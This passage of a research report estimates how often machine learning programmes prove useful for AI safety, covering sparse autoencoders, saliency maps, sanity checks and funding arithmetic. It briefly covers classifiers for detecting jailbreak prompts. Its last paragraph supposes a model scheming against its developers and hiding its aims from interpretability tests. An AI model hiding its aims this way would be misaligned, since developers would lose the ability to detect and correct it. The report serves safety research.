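| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| In extensive clinical use | 1 |

Of these studies, this one is closest to the question about AI safety, because it selected research by what people had hoped for. A favourable trial roughly corresponds to the third level of help (beating a simple baseline), and extensive clinical use to the fourth (affecting decisions about real systems). With a uniform prior, the rate of licensing is about 2 to 11 percent, and the rate of extensive use is about 0.2 to 5 percent. These intervals are much narrower than the one from seven programmes, and more trustworthy because the researchers chose the articles by a rule that did not depend on the outcome.

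If 10 to 12 years passed without a published study of a technology in people, there was little chance that one would follow. If machine learning followed the same pattern, the infinite-width theory would have until about 2030. But software can go into use much faster than a drug, so 12 years may be too long for machine learning.

Industry involvement was the best predictor of a trial. Findings with an industry author moved into clinical testing about eight times as fast as those without one (95 percent confidence interval 3 to 19). Ioannidis (2004), in *Materializing research promises*, suggests that companies mostly develop lines of research they have been part of from the start. Companies may also have picked the more promising findings to begin with, in which case their involvement would predict success without causing it.

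Ioannidis also offers two explanations for the low rate. One is that medicine was bad at turning good discoveries into treatments. The other is that the discoveries were less mature than claimed, because most common diseases are more complicated than researchers assumed, while clinical research had serious faults. The failures in machine learning look more like the second explanation. For example, many people used saliency maps, but the maps did not show what their users needed to know.

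In a much larger study, *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) linked 27 years of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to later patents. About 10 percent of the grants led directly to a patent. Under a looser standard, which counted grants whose articles were later cited by patents, the figure was 30 percent.

*NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), an account from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that the study covered more than 365,000 grants and found no significant difference between basic and applied ones. About 35 percent of the grants aimed at a disease led to patents, compared with 30 percent of the others. Unlike the figures from Project Hindsight and TRACES, these are true rates, because the study also counted grants that led to no patents.

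These figures apply only loosely to AI safety. A patent shows that somebody expected to make money from an idea, not that it made anyone healthier. An article cited in a patent is therefore closer to the first level of help, a citation in safety work, than to the third. The NIH also considers health when it chooses what to fund, even in basic research, whereas most machine learning research is not chosen for its relevance to safety. Finally, drug trials and licensing leave public records. Safety tools have no such records, so their successes would be harder to count.

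### How to measure a rate for machine learning

Researchers could get a better estimate by drawing a random sample from a past year, before anyone looks at which research succeeded. One way to do it would be:

1. Take all the papers from a large machine learning conference in, say, 2016, and draw a few hundred at random.
2. Assign each paper to a research programme, using only what people had published by that year.
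3. Have one group of readers record whether each programme aimed to help safety and whether anyone had said it might. These readers should not look at later work.
4. Fix the standard of help, the deadline and the rule for sharing credit in advance.
5. Have a second group judge what each programme had achieved by the deadline, with at least two people rating each one independently.

This would produce separate rates for research aimed at safety, undirected research that somebody expected to help, and undirected research that nobody had connected with safety. The difference between the last two would show how well people predicted which undirected research would help.

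A random draw of papers includes large programmes more often than small ones. A programme with 50 papers at the conference is ten times as likely to supply a given paper in the sample as one with five. To estimate the rate per programme, researchers can give each sampled paper a weight of one over the size $s_i$ of its programme:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\sum_i h_i/s_i}{\sum_i 1/s_i}$$

Here $h_i$ is 1 if the programme behind paper $i$ was a hit and 0 otherwise. Suppose the sample contains only two papers, one from a successful programme with 50 papers and one from a failed programme with five. The unweighted rate is 50 percent, but the weighted rate is $0.02/0.22$, or about 9 percent. The unweighted rate is still worth reporting because it shows how much of the field's work went into programmes that succeeded.

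The sample would have to be large. Ten hits among 100 randomly chosen programmes would narrow the 95 percent interval to roughly 6 to 17 percent. If only about one programme in 100 succeeds, a sample of that size might easily contain no hits, and researchers would need several hundred programmes to learn much about the rate.

Conference papers would still leave out unpublished research, and companies may use a method in decisions about their models without saying so. Judges might also disagree about where one programme ends and another begins, but they could publish their decisions so others could check how much the result changes with different boundaries.

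### Why a low rate can still be worth paying for

A hit rate gives every success equal weight, but a funder also cares how valuable the successes are. The following invented example compares two collections of 100 programmes, each costing one unit.

| | Few large hits | Many small hits |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 1 worth 500 units and 4 worth 20 each | 50 worth 3 units each |
| Hit rate | 5 percent | 50 percent |
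| Total value | 580 | 150 |
| Value per unit spent | 5.8 | 1.5 |

The collection with a tenth of the hit rate returns almost four times as much. Most of that return comes from a single programme. Without it, the total is only 80 units, less than the cost. If each programme has a 1 percent chance of becoming the very valuable hit, the chance that none of the 100 does is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent, so a funder could lose money even on a good bet.

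A group of only seven programmes has about a 93 percent chance of missing the valuable hit. So we would usually see seven disappointing programmes even if undirected research were an excellent investment on average. But people can use this reasoning to excuse almost any run of failures, so anyone who relies on it should be able to name a very valuable hit or give a good reason to expect one.

### The value of one more researcher

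A safety funder deciding whether to pay for more of this research needs to know what one more researcher would add. Even an accurate average hit rate would not measure that. Companies and universities already pay for a great deal of machine learning research because it improves products or advances careers, and much of it would go ahead without safety funding.

Suppose the value of a field grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it, so that each doubling adds the same amount. In a field of 1,000 people, the average value per person is then about seven times the value that the next person would add. If a field of ten people is otherwise equally useful, the next person to join it would add about 100 times as much as the next person to join the field of 1,000. The logarithm is only an assumption, but some form of diminishing returns seems likely where many groups work on the same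 problem.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues estimated how extra NIH funding for medical research affects patenting. They used quirks in the agency's rules for reviewing grants, which gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million led to a net increase of 2.3 private-sector patents, or about one for every $4.3 million. The finding that 10 percent of grants lead directly to a patent doesn't measure this effect, because some of those patents might have appeared without the grant.

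Research can also speed up AI capabilities, which is harmful if safety work needs more time to catch up. Suppose a programme produces an average of five units of safety benefit per researcher, but other people would have produced 90 percent of a new researcher's share anyway. The new researcher then adds only 0.5 units. If her work also brings forward dangerous capabilities, causing one unit of harm, her net effect is −0.5, despite the programme's high average.

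The harm probably varies widely between programmes. The scaling rule μP, for example, probably does more to bring forward new capabilities than better methods for testing defences do. Two programmes with the same hit rate could therefore differ in whether an extra researcher does good or harm.

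## Would asking for a theory of impact have chosen better research?

A theory of impact is an explicit account of how a piece of research is supposed to lead to safer AI systems. Each of the disappointing programmes already had a plausible story about how it would help. An overseer would look at a saliency map to see what a model relied on, a bound would limit the model's errors, and the theory of wide networks would predict what training produces. The programmes still seem to support asking researchers for a theory of impact, since people who studied machine learning for its own sake produced little that safety researchers could use. But if these disappointments are a reason to distrust undirected research, they are also a reason to distrust plausible stories about impact.

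How useful a story is for choosing research depends on how much more often successes have one than failures:

$$\text{odds of success, given a story} = \text{odds of success} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{story}\mid\text{success})}{\Pr(\text{story}\mid\text{failure})}$$

Asking for a theory of impact hardly helps if almost every failed programme could have had one too. We can't estimate the fraction that could have from the seven hoped-for programmes, since they were listed only if somebody had a theory of impact for them. Most of these theories came from safety researchers, while the people doing the work had other aims. A researcher who had to explain how her saliency map would help an overseer might have tried it on overseers sooner.

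A stricter version of the question is what complete success would let anyone do that they can't do already. This would have counted against generalization bounds, because even a tight bound mostly repeats what a held-out test already shows. The other two main programmes would have passed, since a perfect saliency map would have revealed the problem with the bubbles on Dietterich's slides, and a theory that predicted the coin agent's goal would have been very valuable.

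### Sparse autoencoders

Research that people aimed at safety from the start gives a better test of such stories. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a well-documented case. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so an SAE re-expresses the activations $x$ of a layer as a much longer list of features $z$, most of which are zero:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

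Here $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to minimize $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, so the SAE has to reconstruct the activations while keeping the sum of the feature strengths small. Suppose a layer has two units and the SAE has features in the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. It could represent the activations $(3,4)$ with the first two features at strengths 3 and 4, or with the third alone at strength 5. The penalty favours using the third alone, because 5 is less than the other two features' total of 7.

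Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to a concept the model uses, so that someone could see what the model was representing and perhaps notice if it was deceiving its users.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried SAEs on a practical problem, detecting prompts from users who want to do harm. They compared a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer, with classifiers that use SAE features. They had reason to expect SAEs to do well, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data, and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's refusals) that the classifiers had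 not seen.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A classifier with one SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given only the reconstruction $\hat x$, which suggests that the SAE discarded information about harmful intent.

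Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. This experiment alone would not have led them to change course, but other groups were getting negative results too. Smith and colleagues also reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat the alternatives.

Kantamneni and Engels (2025) were among those groups. They tested classifiers under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled data, where they expected SAEs to have an advantage. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding SAE classifiers to a combination of ordinary ones did not consistently improve its performance. Their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that promising results had "initially tricked" them, and that the improvements disappeared when they tried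 hard to find a strong baseline.

SAEs also did badly at steering, which means making a model's answers include a chosen concept. In the benchmark *AxBench* (2025), simple methods beat them, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebut this. They used posts that people had tagged by topic to find out what each feature represents, and chose the best strength for each feature separately. SAEs then came close to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding small matrices to its weights, but still did worse than prompting. However, Jørgensen and Hansen had first discarded features that seemed unlikely to steer well and kept only the 50 best matches between features and topics. So some features steer well, but a developer may not find a good one for the concept she needs.

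In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and stress how much the results of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) depend on the baseline. SAE classifiers looked good compared with classifiers that read only the activations at the last word, but their advantage shrank when the baseline could combine activations from the whole text. Another benchmark scored how well methods control the language a model answers in. SAEs scored 42.3, while a simple difference between average activations scored 84.5. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods acted on different layers, so the gap may not be entirely due to the SAE.

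Some evidence favours SAEs. They helped Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind find flaws in their data, such as differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless prompts. Correcting these flaws probably helped the linear probe as well, which slightly biased the comparison against SAEs. But Kantamneni and Engels found similar flaws with simpler tools. Smith and colleagues were most hopeful about using SAEs to investigate puzzling failures, and pointed to work by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic on auditing models. A researcher involved in that work later said that semantic search, which looks for text by its meaning, had turned out to be a good baseline for auditing.

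SAEs have also been used commercially. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which is critical of such methods, cites a report by the company Goodfire on SAE-based classifiers used in production at Rakuten to detect personal information. This comes close to the fourth level of help, a decision about a deployed model, although a classifier can be good enough for production without beating an ordinary probe. SAEs clearly reach the second level because they changed what many safety researchers worked on. The case for the third level depends on narrow tasks, such as controlling whether a model writes regular expressions (a compact code for text patterns) when labelled data are scarce.

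### Explanations of random networks

The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The cause was a statistical error. If researchers test 1,000 places at the usual threshold of 5 percent, about 50 will seem to respond by chance.

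*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on explaining AI models has a similar problem, because saliency maps, linear probes, SAEs and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes running the same method on $B$ random networks and counting the number $k$ that score at least as high as the trained one:

$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

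If none of 20 random networks does as well as the trained one, $p$ is $\tfrac{1}{21}$, or 0.048, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Some versions of the test need at most one extra run of the model.

The paper applied the test to linear probes on BERT, using 100 random copies of the model. Probes that judged whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. This is probably because random layers still pass on some information about which words are in the review. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. A probe that located places on a map from their names also did significantly better on the final layers of a trained model than on random copies, so a real effect can pass the test.

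Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of check on SAEs. Researchers usually measure how readable features are by having a language model describe each feature, then testing whether the description predicts where the feature is active. In many settings, SAEs for random models scored about as well as SAEs for trained ones. But features from the random models tended to respond to only one or a few words, while features from the trained models became more abstract in later layers. The SAEs therefore picked up something produced by training that the standard score did not measure.

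In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained model but restricted what the sparse autoencoder (SAE) could learn. The restricted and ordinary SAEs scored 0.87 and 0.90 for readability, 0.69 and 0.72 for classifying text, and 0.73 and 0.72 for changing one fact without disturbing others.

However, the closest competitor was only partly random. Its feature directions could move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points, so a direction that started at a right angle to a real feature could still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the reconstruction score fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6.

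Their experiment with artificial data is stronger evidence against SAEs because the true features were known. Three of four SAE designs accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the 3,200 features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

### What one directed programme can show

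SAEs, like saliency maps, gave people something readable to look at and became popular, then did badly against random controls and simple baselines. So a safety aim and a plausible story are not enough to make research useful.

This does not show that aiming at safety makes no difference. SAEs are a single programme, included here because critics examined them closely. Comparing how often directed and undirected programmes succeed would require samples of both that were similar in age, size and the strictness of their tests. Researchers have applied SAEs to language models for only a few years, and tested them against strong baselines early.

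Directed and undirected research also overlap. Heap and colleagues trace the idea behind SAEs to work from the 1990s in which neuroscientists explained how cells in the visual cortex represent images, on the assumption that only a few cells are active at once. The neuroscientists did not have AI safety in mind. If their work deserves part of the credit for SAEs, undirected research is partly responsible for the successes and failures of a directed programme.

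### Arguments over theories of impact

The commenter who called Hobbhahn's science of deep learning one of the least useful areas for an alignment researcher gave two main reasons. Many academic groups had already tried to explain why deep learning works without settling the question, so a few more people probably wouldn't settle it either. An explanation could also speed up capabilities. For example, if researchers found that only part of some component mattered, developers could remove the rest and build a larger model. The commenter wanted an argument that the gains for safety would be greater than the gains for capabilities, and thought this was easier to argue for interpretability.

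Another participant replied that training already works so well that developers have little need to understand it, which leaves plenty of easy discoveries for safety researchers. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* proposes a theory of impact for the field. Research that assumes a lot about future AI systems is easier to do but more likely to become irrelevant, and according to the post, assuming only that they will be neural networks is a good compromise. For example, if networks always learn the most useful skills first, a sudden jump in ability late in training is less likely. One commenter objected that human values would also have to survive a later change to systems that are not neural networks.

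A discussion of singular learning theory was more productive, because two participants agreed on a test even though they still disagreed about how the theory would help make AI go well. One distrusted work close to fundamental science that had no clear path to that goal. The other, a mathematician who favoured the theory, thought researchers had already covered most of the distance from pure theory to practice, but conceded that the results had yet to arrive. He asked whether it would help if the theory made non-obvious predictions about how fine-tuning changes a model and experiments confirmed them. The sceptic said that useful predictions of a model's behaviour would change his mind considerably.

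Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching and was one of Smith's co-authors, collected 19 reasons why interpretability might reduce the risk from AI. A small group rated them, and of the reasons they favoured, the most controversial was that interpretability could be used to audit a finished model. One critic argued that an audit achieves little, because a safe model would have been safe without one, and if a model is dangerous, a less careful company may release a similar one anyway. He later added that he had undersold audits, because a company known to audit its models might give its rivals less reason to race.

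Nanda has since said that he goes back and forth on how much researchers should think about theories of impact in their daily work. He thinks it is useful to have several in mind, and prefers this to planning backwards from a single fragile one. On this view, the 19 reasons help researchers notice opportunities, but a funder could not use them to rank projects.

In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a more formal approach, in which researchers analyse how their work would reduce catastrophic risk and whether it improves safety more than general capabilities. This could flag work such as the scaling rule μP, which mainly makes training cheaper. Saliency maps would probably have passed, because they had a clear use in oversight and did little to speed up capabilities.

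### Cheap tests before large investments

A middle position is to let researchers start with any reasonable idea but make further investment depend on quick, early tests. These could include a random control, a comparison with the simplest alternative, and a real task that matters to someone with no interest in the method. Smith and colleagues adopted a rule of this kind, reasoning that SAEs should "enable us to do something new today" if they were eventually going to serve ambitious goals.

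Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, add that claims about a model's internals should be predictive. They describe a feature that seemed to represent a model's refusals in chat data but did not carry over to ordinary web text. Testing the feature on a few web pages could have revealed this.

The table estimates how long it took for someone to run such tests. The last dates come from the studies described in this report, but someone may have run a similar test earlier.

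| Programme | Cheap test | Possible from | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Compare maps of trained and random networks | 2013 | 2018 |
| Saliency maps | See whether people find planted faults | 2013 | 2020 |
| Infinite-width theory | Compare the linearized network's accuracy with an ordinary network's | 2018 | 2020 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Compare SAE classifiers with linear probes | 2023 | 2025 |

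In the five years before the randomization test, researchers introduced many of the methods it examined, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Researchers compared SAEs with strong baselines sooner, but only after companies had scaled SAEs up to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

Generalization bounds had the longest delay. Calculating the bound of 1,500 percentage points requires only the number of parameters and the number of training images, so it was possible as soon as networks had more parameters than examples. But the random-label experiment did not appear until 2016, more than 40 years after the VC dimension was introduced.

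An invented example shows what early tests might save. Suppose that 10 of 100 programmes would help safety, and that each programme costs 10 units to fund and 1 unit to test early. Nine of the 10 successes and 60 of the 90 failures have a plausible story, while 8 of the successes and 18 of the failures pass the test.

| Rule | Programmes funded | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund everything | 100 | 10 | 100 |
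| Fund those with a plausible story | 69 | 9 | 77 |
| Test everything and fund those that pass | 26 | 8 | 45 |

The test more than halves the cost per success but rejects two of the ten successes. If one success is worth far more than all the others together, the test has a 20 percent chance of rejecting it.

Real programmes carry the same risk. A funder who dropped infinite-width theory in 2020, after ordinary networks beat their linearized versions, would have done so before TRAK used that linear approximation to trace a model's outputs to its training data. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its tests because such work is meant to produce hypotheses. A failed test is therefore a better reason to withhold a large investment than to stop all work on an idea.

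Passing an early test can also mislead researchers. In 2023, researchers found that readability scores differed between SAE features from trained and random single-layer models. Heap and colleagues found that the gap narrowed in larger models, so researchers need to repeat early tests as they scale a method up.

Early tests are least useful for dangers that do not exist yet. The sceptic in the singular learning theory discussion pointed out that nobody has a model known to be scheming against its developers, so methods for examining a model's internals cannot be tried on one. Researchers can build stand-ins with planted faults, but a method that works on those may fail on a model that hides its aims for its own reasons.
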